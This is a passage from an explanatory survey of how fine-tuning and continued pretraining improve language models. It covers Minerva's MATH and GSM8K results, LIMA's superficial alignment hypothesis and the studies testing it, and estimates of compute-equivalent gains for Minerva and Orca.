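For MATH, the team showed each model four solved problems and then the new one. The model wrote a solution of up to 512 tokens, and a program checked only the final answer. The team also used two tests of wider scientific knowledge. OCWCourses has 272 undergraduate problems that the team collected from MIT's free course materials, in subjects from solid-state chemistry to special relativity. MMLU-STEM has multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects such as physics, biology and computer science.

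| Test | Size | PaLM, one answer | Minerva, one answer | Gain from training (points) | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8B | 1.5% | 14.1% | 12.6 | 25.4% |
| | 62B | 4.4% | 27.6% | 23.2 | 43.4% |
| | 540B | 8.8% | 33.6% | 24.8 | 50.3% |
| OCWCourses | 8B | 1.5% | 7.7% | 6.2 | 12.5% |
| | 62B | 5.9% | 12.9% | 7.0 | 23.5% |
| | 540B | 7.1% | 17.6% | 10.5 | 30.8% |
| GSM8K | 8B | 4.1% | 16.2% | 12.1 | 28.4% |
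| | 62B | 33.0% | 52.4% | 19.4 | 68.5% |
| | 540B | 56.5% | 58.8% | 2.3 | 78.5% |
| MMLU-STEM | 8B | 22.0% | 35.6% | 13.6 | 43.4% |
| | 62B | 39.1% | 53.9% | 14.8 | 63.5% |
| | 540B | 58.7% | 63.9% | 5.2 | 75.0% |

On MATH, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which has 63 times as many parameters. Davidson and colleagues derive a compute-equivalent gain of more than 67 from that comparison.

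Google's announcement listed only the voted scores and compared Minerva's 50.3% on MATH with an earlier record of 6.9%. Voting accounts for a large part of that difference. Minerva's voted score was 41.5 points above PaLM 540B's single-answer score, with 24.8 points coming from training and 16.7 from voting. On GSM8K, training added 2.3 points and voting added 19.7. Voting also works without special training. PaLM 540B reached 74.4% on GSM8K with a vote among 40 answers, so with voting for both models, Minerva's training added 4.1 points.

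On MMLU-STEM, the vote column reflects written reasoning as well as voting. For the single-answer score, the researchers took the option the model gave the highest probability, with no written working. For the vote, the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer.

Voting on one MATH problem with the 540B model takes up to 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, so voting on about 2.4 million problems would use as much compute as the continued pretraining. Voting also requires problems with a definite final answer, so it can't be used for proofs. Choosing the solution to which the model gives the highest probability had helped Codex-S but was little use here. With that method the 62B model scored 23.8% on MATH, less than the 26.5% it got from a single answer under the same grading.

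The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored above 40% on MATH using a majority vote over its sampled answers. The 2021 scaling trend had implied that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach that score. Leading models now solve nearly all of MATH, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

### Tests for memorisation

Some MATH problems are online, so a corpus of mathematical web pages could easily contain them. The team ran three checks, all with the 62B model.

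The researchers first searched the web pages for test problems. They took the 100 problems that the model had answered correctly with the largest majorities, because a memorised problem should produce strong agreement among the model's answers. They then used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared sequences of words, to compare these problems with passages of the corpus, and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained a question from the test. The search covered only 2% of the 5,000 test problems, though these were the ones where memorisation was most suspected.

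For the second check, the researchers altered 20 problems that the model had solved. In one, Jenny doubles her free throws at every practice and makes 48 at the fifth, and the model must work out how many she made at the first. A light rewording replaced free throws with three-pointers. Another version changed the numbers, so that she triples her free throws each time and makes 54 at the third practice. Over 64 attempts at each problem, these changes didn't clearly tend to lower accuracy. Accuracy fell somewhat when the researchers rewrote the problems more heavily, for instance by turning Jenny into a tennis player called Roger who serves aces. They didn't count this as clear evidence of memorisation, because it is hard to rewrite a problem that much without making it harder. Some decline was also likely because they had picked only problems that the model could solve. A sample of 20 problems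 is also too small to reveal a small effect.

The third check covered all 5,000 problems in the test. The team compared 256 of the model's solutions to each problem with the official solution and found a close match (a BLEU score of at least 80) for only 160 problems. Most of the matching solutions were short. When the team removed solutions that resembled the official ones and recounted the votes, accuracy dropped little, if at all.

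The checks don't rule out a few leaked problems. But memorisation could explain the 62B model's 23-point gain only if the model had memorised well over 1,000 problems. If it had, the search through the 100 most likely cases should have found some of them.

### What the models got wrong

To see what a larger model does better, the researchers looked at problems where the 8B and 62B models each clearly favoured one answer but only one model was right. The larger model was right on 201 of these and the smaller on 15. Of the smaller model's 201 errors, 82 came from faulty reasoning, 70 from miscalculation, 22 from misunderstanding the question and 16 from relying on a false fact. In one miscalculation, the model squared each term of √400 = √81 + √n separately and got n = 319 instead of 121.

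Minerva had no calculator, so its long calculations were error-prone. The 540B model got over 80% of 10-digit additions right, but only a little over 20% of 18-digit additions.

The automatic check doesn't catch right answers reached through wrong reasoning. The team read the 62B model's solutions to 100 random MATH problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers relied on flawed or incomplete reasoning. The rate was below 5% for the easiest problems and 30% for the hardest. Excluding these answers would lower the model's 27.6% score by about two points.

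Right answers reached by faulty reasoning inflate a model's score more when it has many attempts. The 62B model found the right answer to 84.5% of MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, but the team estimated that those attempts included a sound solution for only about two thirds of all problems. One problem was to count the whole numbers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. In one attempt, the model took 25³ and 250³ to be the first and last cubes in the list. It then subtracted their rounded logarithms, added one and concluded that there were four cubes. There are four, so its answer of 222 counted as correct.

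### Why the largest model gained so little on GSM8K

Undertraining can't be the whole reason the 540B model gained only 2.3 points. It saw less than a quarter of the tokens that the 62B model did, but the same short training added 24.8 points on MATH, more than at either smaller size.

GSM8K and MATH require different skills. GSM8K's problems are in everyday English, and a large general model learns most of what they require from ordinary text. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, note that PaLM scored 58% in their test, close to the 60% average of children aged 9 to 12. They suspect that giving every digit its own token helped. Training on research papers and pages full of formulas adds little to these skills. But MATH problems are written in LaTeX and require algebra, trigonometry and other techniques that such pages discuss at length.

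Results from the smaller models support this explanation. PaLM 8B and 62B were much weaker at GSM8K than the 540B model, and training on the mathematical corpus raised their scores by 12 and 19 points. The corpus seems to have taught them skills that the largest model had already acquired through size. Gains on MMLU-STEM were similarly uneven, at about 14 points for the two smaller models and 5 for the largest. On MATH and OCWCourses, where even PaLM 540B scored below 10%, the gain instead grew with size. In a parallel case from coding, Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM 540B performed about as well as Codex-12B after training on a fiftieth as much Python.

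Minerva still had room to improve on GSM8K, as its 78.5% score with majority voting shows. The largest model could solve many more of the problems than it got right with a single answer, so some of its errors came from unreliability. Continued pretraining on papers and web pages did little to improve reliability.

### New ability or better access to old ability

Minerva's gain on MATH could have come from learning mathematics or from learning to use what PaLM already knew. In one experiment in the paper, the team fine-tuned PaLM 8B on MATH's own training problems, which show the model what the questions and answers look like. Its score rose from 1.5% to 5.6% at best. Minerva 8B reached 14.1% without that training, so familiarity with the format explains at most a third of its gain. The comparison favors fine-tuning, because the researchers chose the fine-tuned version with the best test score.

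The same fine-tuning did not improve Minerva 8B, whose score slipped to between 12.9% and 13.4%. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning adds less when the earlier training data is better and more varied. The model had apparently already gained from continued pretraining whatever it could get from a few thousand solved problems.

Minerva therefore probably learned a good deal of mathematics from its corpus. The researchers note that its solutions depend on remembered facts such as square roots and trigonometric identities. But PaLM had not been trained on the papers or the mathematical web pages, so some of the gain may come from reading LaTeX better rather than doing mathematics better. Scores for PaLM with 256 attempts per MATH problem would help separate these effects, but the paper reports repeated attempts on MATH only for Minerva.

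## LIMA and the claim that a thousand examples are enough (2023)

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta and three universities reported in *LIMA* that they had turned a base model into a competitive chat assistant with 1,000 examples. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, compared with at least 26 billion for Minerva's training on mathematics. The researchers took this as strong evidence that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining. However, they measured how much people liked the model's answers and did not test whether the answers were correct.

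### The superficial alignment hypothesis

A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. In 2023 developers usually turned base models into assistants by supervised fine-tuning, sometimes on millions of examples. Many then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Zhou and colleagues call this whole process alignment.

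LIMA proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. A base model has trained on jokes, advertisements, quarrels and expert advice, and it can continue any of them. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning only has to make it write like the expert every time. The paper infers from the hypothesis that a rather small set of examples should be enough.

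The corollary is easier to test than the hypothesis, but confirming the corollary would not prove the hypothesis, because a thousand examples could be enough to teach a helpful style even if larger datasets also taught new abilities. The paper doesn't define the boundary between format and capability. A formal version of the hypothesis from 2026 was an attempt to define it.

### Choosing and writing the examples

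Four fifths of the examples came from public websites or existing datasets, and the team wrote the rest. The last column is calculated from the average lengths.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 17% |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 119 | 530 | 17% |
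| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 48% |
| Reddit, story prompts | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 2% |
| Written by the team | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

The team sampled from 174 sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on the answers. The topics ranged from programming to cooking. For each highly rated question, the team took the top answer if that answer scored at least 10. It dropped answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers. From wikiHow it took how-to articles in 19 categories, with the title as the prompt and the article as the response. It chose the Reddit examples by hand because highly rated posts there are often jokes.

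Team members also wrote 200 prompts and answered them in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question first. Thirteen of these prompts were toxic or malicious, and the answers partly or fully refused them. The last 50 examples each came from a different task in Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

Most of the effort behind LIMA was human work. The team wrote about 67,000 tokens of answers, or some 50,000 words, the length of a short novel. The Stack Exchange answers also depended on years of unpaid writing and voting. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the effort of making such examples, which is hard to scale up.

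### Training and compute share

The team fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, the largest of Meta's LLaMA base models, for 15 epochs. With 32 examples per batch, the run updated the parameters only about 470 times.

During LIMA's training, perplexity (a measure that rises with the loss) increased on 2,000 unseen Stack Exchange examples. This is normally a sign that a model is memorising its training data, but ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers increased too. The team therefore couldn't decide when to stop by watching the loss on unseen text, as developers often do. Instead, they compared answers to 50 separate development prompts and picked a saved version of the model by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs.

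Fifteen passes over 750,000 tokens come to 11.25 million tokens. Meta had pretrained LLaMA 65B on 1.4 trillion, so the compute share is

11.25 million ÷ 1.4 trillion ≈ 0.0008%

The share is between 0.0003% and 0.0005% if we count only the epochs up to the chosen version. The whole run took about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly ten hours on one Nvidia A100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, although a model this large has to be spread over several chips. As a share of pretraining compute, LIMA's fine-tuning was about 1/4,000 of Minerva 540B's and 1/40,000 of Codex's.

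### The human study and its ties

For the main test, the team used 300 new prompts. Seventy came from Reddit, and team members who had not written the training prompts supplied the other 230. According to the paper, the two groups of writers had been in contact and shared some ideas about what to ask. Each model answered every prompt once. Crowd workers then saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or said neither was significantly better.

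LIMA's answers were judged equal or preferable in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. A critical forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, lists the wins and losses included in these comparisons. The ties and the last column in the table below are calculated from these figures.

| LIMA compared with | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | LIMA worse | LIMA's share of wins without ties |
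|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 56% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 44% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 24% |

The headline figures count every tie in LIMA's favour. If ties are counted for the other model instead, GPT-4 was equal or preferred in 82% of cases and Bard in 67%. Bard and LIMA can both exceed half because ties count for each of them. The forum post's author estimated that, if raters had not been allowed to choose ties, they would have preferred LIMA in 29% of cases against GPT-4, 45% against Bard and 54% against DaVinci003.

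With 300 prompts, the results against Bard and DaVinci003 are also close to what chance could produce. If raters had no preference, a split as uneven as 44% to 35% would occur nearly one time in ten. GPT-4's advantage over LIMA is far too large to be explained by chance.

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most informative because the team trained it from the same base model as LIMA, while the other models also differ from LIMA in their pretraining. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. LIMA won twice as often as it lost, which is good evidence that its small dataset taught a better chat style than Alpaca's large one. But Alpaca's responses average 51 tokens, according to figures in Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), *Long Is More for Alignment*, so its dataset contains only about four times as much response text as LIMA's thousand examples.

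### Grading, ablations and thirty dialogues

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 as excellent, passed 19 for meeting the request, and failed 6. Of the 50 prompts, 43 resembled a training example in format. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, the team added 13 more prompts to the remaining 7. Of the 20 answers, 9 were excellent, 7 passed and 4 failed. These results are close to those for the original 50, but 20 answers are far too few to detect a moderate decline.

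On 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and described how to give it. One objection in the forum post is that the team never gave these prompts to the other models, so the 80% has no baseline. Another is that RLHF exists largely to prevent such failures, which a study of average preference can easily miss.

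To find out which properties of the data mattered, the team trained LLaMA 7B on different datasets and had ChatGPT rate the answers from 1 to 6. These runs mostly used 2,000 examples because training the smaller model on 1,000 was less stable. Diverse Stack Exchange questions gave better results than wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the rating by half a point. Increasing the number of filtered examples up to 16-fold made no difference.

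The rating scale behind these results covers relevance, clarity, completeness and detail, but not whether an answer is correct. Its top grade requires a clear structure, achieved through headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A plateau on this scale therefore shows that more examples didn't improve the presentation, but the model may still have learned something from them.

The most persuasive evidence for the hypothesis comes from a smaller experiment. LIMA's training data had no multi-turn conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The team then trained a new version from the base model, adding 30 dialogues to the original 1,000 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues are very few to learn conversation from, so the base model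 must already have had most of the ability. In a similar test, adding six examples made LIMA much better at following instructions about a document's structure. The tests were small and the team judged the results itself, but the effect on dialogue was large.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

LIMA reports no accuracy scores for mathematics, programming or any other domain, which was the forum post's main complaint. One reader defended the paper by replying that fine-tuning of this kind is unlikely to raise scores on knowledge tests anyway. Another argued that human judgement may be more reliable than public benchmarks, whose questions leak into training data, and that GPT-4 was a very demanding model to compare against.

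The first reply is good because Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning will leave knowledge unchanged, so flat scores on a knowledge test would have supported it. But the study included no such test, so it can't show whether the model kept its knowledge or lost some while learning to write more attractively.

A compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated from the study because the team didn't report scores on the 300 prompts for plain LLaMA 65B or for plain models with different amounts of pretraining.

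Even with those scores, converting a gain in preference into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute would be misleading. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's models to score answers from 1 to 5. The plain 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 2.90 and the plain 70-billion-parameter version 3.33, while the smaller model reached 4.33 with a better prompt. Ten times the parameters added 0.43 points and the prompt added 1.43. If that trend continued, matching the prompt's gain through pretraining would take about 2,000 times the compute, even though the prompt didn't change the model's parameters.

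Fine-tuning can even raise a model's preference ratings while lowering its accuracy. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), released in the same month as the LIMA paper, reported on LLaMA models trained on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, a figure that counts ties in the models' favor, as LIMA's headline figures do. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

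The models had learned ChatGPT's style. GPT-4 judged 57% of the base model's answers to be authoritative in tone, compared with 98% after training on the largest dataset. In one example, the imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but was completely wrong. Raters without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors.

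Those models were trained on up to 150 million tokens, 200 times as many as LIMA's dataset contains, so LIMA may not have lost as much accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues agree with much of the hypothesis. They conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that modest fine-tuning mainly helps extract knowledge already in the model. When they trained on 6,000 short factual questions and answers instead, accuracy on Natural Questions rose to 22% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger.

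In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, either on LIMA's examples or on sets of more than 56,000 questions with mostly short answers. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the LIMA-trained models, but those models did worse on a suite of 34 standard benchmarks than the ones trained on the larger sets.

Models fine-tuned on a random sample of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the larger sets did about as well on the benchmarks as models fine-tuned on the full sets, so the number of examples does not explain the difference in benchmark scores. The models trained on these samples did badly when GPT-4 was the judge. Combining 1,000 of the sampled examples with LIMA's 1,000 gave good results on both measures. This supports the claim that small datasets can be enough, provided the examples resemble the task. It also shows that LIMA's 1,000 examples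 were not a good choice for every purpose.

### A thousand long answers, chosen automatically

Zhou and colleagues attributed LIMA's success to careful selection and writing. Zhao and colleagues tried a selection rule that took much less work. They took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written examples, trained Llama 2 7B on them, and compared it with the same model trained on LIMA's data. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on the longest responses won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. The longest responses also gave better results on Mistral 7B, winning 44.2% to 33.9%, but LIMA's data did better on Llama 2 13B, winning 44.3% to 36.2%.

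A judge's preference for long answers can't alone explain these results, because the two versions of Llama 2 7B wrote answers of similar length, averaging 225 tokens after training on the longest responses and 212 after training on LIMA's data. The rule also selected different examples than a quality check would have, since GPT-3.5 gave most of the longest responses only a middling score. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite those responses with more detail and better structure, models trained on the new set beat those trained on LIMA's data for all three base models, winning about 60% of comparisons and losing about 20%.

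A thousand examples were again enough to beat the full 52,000, and these results are evidence against the idea that so few examples work only if people curate them with great care. This method does depend on other models, one to write the original dataset and another to revise the selected examples.

Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. Plain Llama 2 7B averaged 53.1%, the version trained on LIMA's data 55.9%, and the version trained on the rewritten long answers 56.4%. Training on LIMA's data may therefore have made the model better at using what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers left out HellaSwag, a test of common sense, because some of its examples also appear in LIMA's training data. They left out GSM8K because none of the models did well enough at arithmetic for a useful comparison.

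### Prompting without any training

If fine-tuning only selects a style, a few examples in the prompt might select it just as well. Lin and colleagues first measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's output. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token the chat version had chosen, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and the beginnings of apologies.

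This evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than the percentages make it seem. At each position the base model was given everything the chat version had already written, so the test shows that it can continue a good answer that has already been started. A few tokens can also determine whether an answer is right. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and a single wrong digit can make a calculation wrong.

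In a more direct experiment, Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three sample answers in the style of a polite assistant. With this prompt, the base Mistral 7B scored 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for its fine-tuned version. Llama 2 70B scored 4.74, slightly above its chat version's 4.67, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47. A prompt doesn't change the parameters, so whatever made these answers good must have come from the base model or the prompt. The open models remained weak at programming and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues note that coding may still need fine-tuning.

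Later tests were less favourable to prompting. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested URIAL on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Llama 2 70B with URIAL scored 7.11, close to the 7.20 of its official fine-tuned version. The gap was much larger for Llama 3 70B (6.40 against 8.74) and for the base version of GPT-4 (6.50 against 8.99).

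Much of the gap came from the second turn, where prompted Llama 3 70B scored 5.09 and its fine-tuned version 8.51. URIAL's examples show only one turn. When the researchers extended them to two, the second-turn score of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned version's 7.73. Part of URIAL's success also came from its settings for choosing tokens. With the same settings and no examples, plain Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on the first turn, compared with 6.99 with the full prompt.

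The official fine-tuned versions had gone through far more training than LIMA, so their lead is weak evidence about what a thousand examples can do. A fairer comparison used the same examples for prompting and for fine-tuning. With high-quality examples, the two methods did about equally well on the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. Fine-tuning on a small dataset therefore seems to add little to what a good prompt can do for a single answer, but it makes the behaviour more dependable in a longer conversation.

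### Reasoning scores that keep rising

The hypothesis is most likely to hold for chat style, because a base model has already seen so many well-written answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested it on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or multi-step reasoning. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. On this curve, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, with no plateau at a thousand examples.

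They also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and one on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging instructions from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version only 0.24%. Some of the accuracy gap may be due to format, since the GSM8K examples also taught the model how to present a final answer. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a model can win a preference study and still be poor at mathematics.

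To separate style from reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the errors of models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 or all of the examples. Formatting errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors continued to fall. The paper also reports that total errors correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with formatting errors, with r² values of 0.98 and 0.93 in mathematics. The continuing fall in reasoning errors is better evidence than this difference in correlation, which is weak because it comes from only four versions of each model.

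Accuracy could still be rising because fine-tuning elicits abilities the model already had rather than teaching it new ones. The paper doesn't report scores for repeated attempts, which would help distinguish the two. The examples were also quite short, unlike the long reasoning traces that s1 and LIMO used when they returned to small datasets in 2025.

The researchers did show that fine-tuning can add facts. They trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events that happened after its training data ended, such as which singer had the most-streamed song of 2023. They then asked questions that needed one more step, such as who that singer's father is. Accuracy on these rose from 12% to 37%, and from 27% to 55% for a version that had first practised multi-step questions. This refutes the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues summarise it, that a model learns everything in pretraining. But Zhou and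 colleagues had written "almost entirely", which is compatible with fine-tuning adding a hundred facts.

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found a similar split between form and reasoning. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning showed a 1-billion-parameter model only the form of an answer, but that was enough preparation for reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning.

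## Converting the gains into pretraining compute (December 2023)

Minerva's results, unlike LIMA's, can be converted into a compute-equivalent gain, because Google published scores for three sizes of PaLM with and without the extra training. In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues used such published scores to survey 16 ways of improving a finished model, including prompting methods, tools and fine-tuning. They concluded that most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would, and that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. They estimated that Minerva's extra training was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by between 5 and 1,700, depending on the test, but it took well over 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

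### Estimates without experiments

The researchers ran no models themselves. They looked for pairs of models from the same family in which the smaller model had been enhanced and the larger had not. If the smaller model scores higher, the ratio of the larger model's pretraining compute to the smaller's is a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If it scores slightly lower, the ratio is a rough estimate.

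They can also fit a line when the family has models of at least three sizes. This log-linear method assumes every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. A simpler version needs only two models. In one case, about 200 times the pretraining compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%. A better way of checking solutions added 8 points to the smaller model's score, so the CEG of the checking method was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

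If a test has several suitable pairs, they usually keep the one with the highest CEG. This is reasonable for finding the strongest lower bound, but it exaggerates the typical gain if the enhancement helps some model sizes more than others.

### Minerva on MATH

All the PaLM models trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.74 × 10²² operations for PaLM 8B and 2.53 × 10²⁴ for PaLM 540B, about 67 times as many. Minerva 8B scored 14.1% on MATH and PaLM 540B scored 8.8%, so the CEG is above 67.

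A point estimate takes one more step. Going from PaLM 8B to PaLM 540B added 7.3 points, while Minerva's training added 12.6 points to the 8B model. On a straight line, the equivalent increase in compute is

67^(12.6 ÷ 7.3) ≈ 1,400

Davidson and colleagues report 1,700. The difference probably comes from the fit, since a least-squares line through all three PaLM scores gives about 1,600.

If the estimate of 1,700 were right, a plain PaLM would need 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations to score 14.1%, which is 25 times the compute of PaLM 540B and three times what Davidson and colleagues assume for GPT-4. Yet OpenAI's davinci-002, a general model from before GPT-4, scored 19.1% on the same test, according to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. Its training data may have included more mathematics or code than PaLM's, but the result suggests that the line underestimates what more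 general training can do. Davidson and colleagues also call some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high.

### The same training on other tests and model sizes

On GSM8K, PaLM 540B scored 52.4 points higher than PaLM 8B, and Minerva's training added 12.1 points to the 8B model. The same calculation gives a CEG of 67^(12.1/52.4), or about 2.6. PaLM 540B had 8.7 times the compute of PaLM 62B and scored 23.5 points higher, while Minerva's training added 19.4 points to the 62B model. The CEG for the 62B model is therefore 8.7^(19.4/23.5), or about 6.

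The paper's table has eight estimates for Minerva, covering four tests with and without majority voting. For GSM8K without voting, the paper reports 5, but a three-point fit at 8B gives only 2.4. The same fit reproduces the other seven estimates to within about 12%. The published 5 may come from the 62B model, or it may be a mistake.

At 8B parameters, Minerva's training added almost the same number of points on both tests, 12.6 on MATH and 12.1 on GSM8K, but the CEG is over 500 times higher on MATH. This is because 67 times the pretraining compute raised PaLM's score by 52.4 points on GSM8K and by only 7.3 on MATH. A very high CEG can therefore mainly reflect how little general pretraining improved the score.

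OCWCourses, the set of 272 undergraduate problems, is a more extreme case. PaLM 540B scored only 1.2 points higher than PaLM 62B, a difference of about three problems. With those two models as the baseline, Minerva 62B has a CEG of roughly 300,000. If PaLM 540B had solved three fewer problems, the CEG would have been close to infinite.

The shape of the fitted curve matters just as much. Test scores usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off towards 100%, so many researchers fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. In the simplest version, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p/(1−p), by the same factor. The table shows the results of applying both curves to the published scores. Each curve passes through the scores of PaLM 8B and 540B for the 8B model, and through those of PaLM 62B and 540B for the two larger models.

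| Model | MATH, straight line | MATH, S-curve | GSM8K, straight line | GSM8K, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 1,400 | 220 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Minerva 62B | 90,000 | 480 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Minerva 540B | 200,000 | 130 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The S-curve estimates for MATH are much lower and vary less between model sizes, which makes them more believable. But three PaLM models are too few to show which curve is right, and every MATH estimate in the table extrapolates beyond the largest of them. The bound of 67 is the only figure for MATH that doesn't depend on a curve. On GSM8K the gain was modest for the smaller models and close to nothing for the largest.

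### Charging for the fine-tuning

The CEG compares two amounts of pretraining and leaves out the compute used for the enhancement. Minerva 8B's continued pretraining added 21% to its total compute, so a fairer calculation divides the CEG by 1.21. The lower bound on MATH then falls from 67 to 55, the straight-line estimate from 1,400 to about 1,200, and the estimate for GSM8K from 2.6 to 2.2. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the curve.

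Comparing the extra compute each approach needs is more useful. By the straight-line estimate, matching Minerva 8B on GSM8K through general pretraining would take another 160% of PaLM 8B's compute, nearly eight times the 21% that Minerva used. For the 540B model, it would take another 24%, about seven times Minerva's 3.3%. Continued pretraining therefore took less compute to raise the score, even for the 540B model, where it helped least. However, that model's gain of 2.3 points on about 1,000 test questions could easily be chance.

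The survey's summary table lists Minerva's fine-tuning compute as about 10% of pretraining compute and its CEG on mathematics as above 67, but these figures describe different models. The 10% is an estimate for the 540B model, which has no larger PaLM to compare it with. The bound of 67 is for the 8B model, whose fine-tuning used 21% as much compute as its pretraining.

### Orca and its teachers

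Orca, a chat model from 2023, is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its developers prompted both models to explain their reasoning in detail. Davidson and colleagues count 6 million examples and four epochs, and assume 1,000 tokens per example. They estimate that the fine-tuning took 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2.5% of the pretraining compute. As a check, they calculated the compute from the reported hardware, 20 A100 chips for 200 hours, and got a similar 2.2 × 10²¹.

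Their estimate of the gain, a CEG of about 10, is much weaker. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, so they divided ChatGPT's training compute by Orca's. OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's compute, so they assumed it lay between GPT-3's and a tenth of GPT-4's, which is 4 to 24 times Orca's, and took the geometric midpoint. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, and OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT too. A model without fine-tuning would probably need even more compute to match Orca, so on this count 10 may be too low.

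The 2.5% excludes the teachers' compute. A teacher the size of GPT-3 would use about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations to process 6 million questions and generate the answers, which would roughly double the total. The method also requires a teacher stronger than the model being fine-tuned.

### Puzzles that a model writes for itself

*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) did not use a stronger teacher. It used programming puzzles, each a short Python function that returns True only for a correct answer. One puzzle is to find a number that gives 174,653 when added to 50,000. The solver must write a program that produces a correct answer, which the Python interpreter can check automatically.

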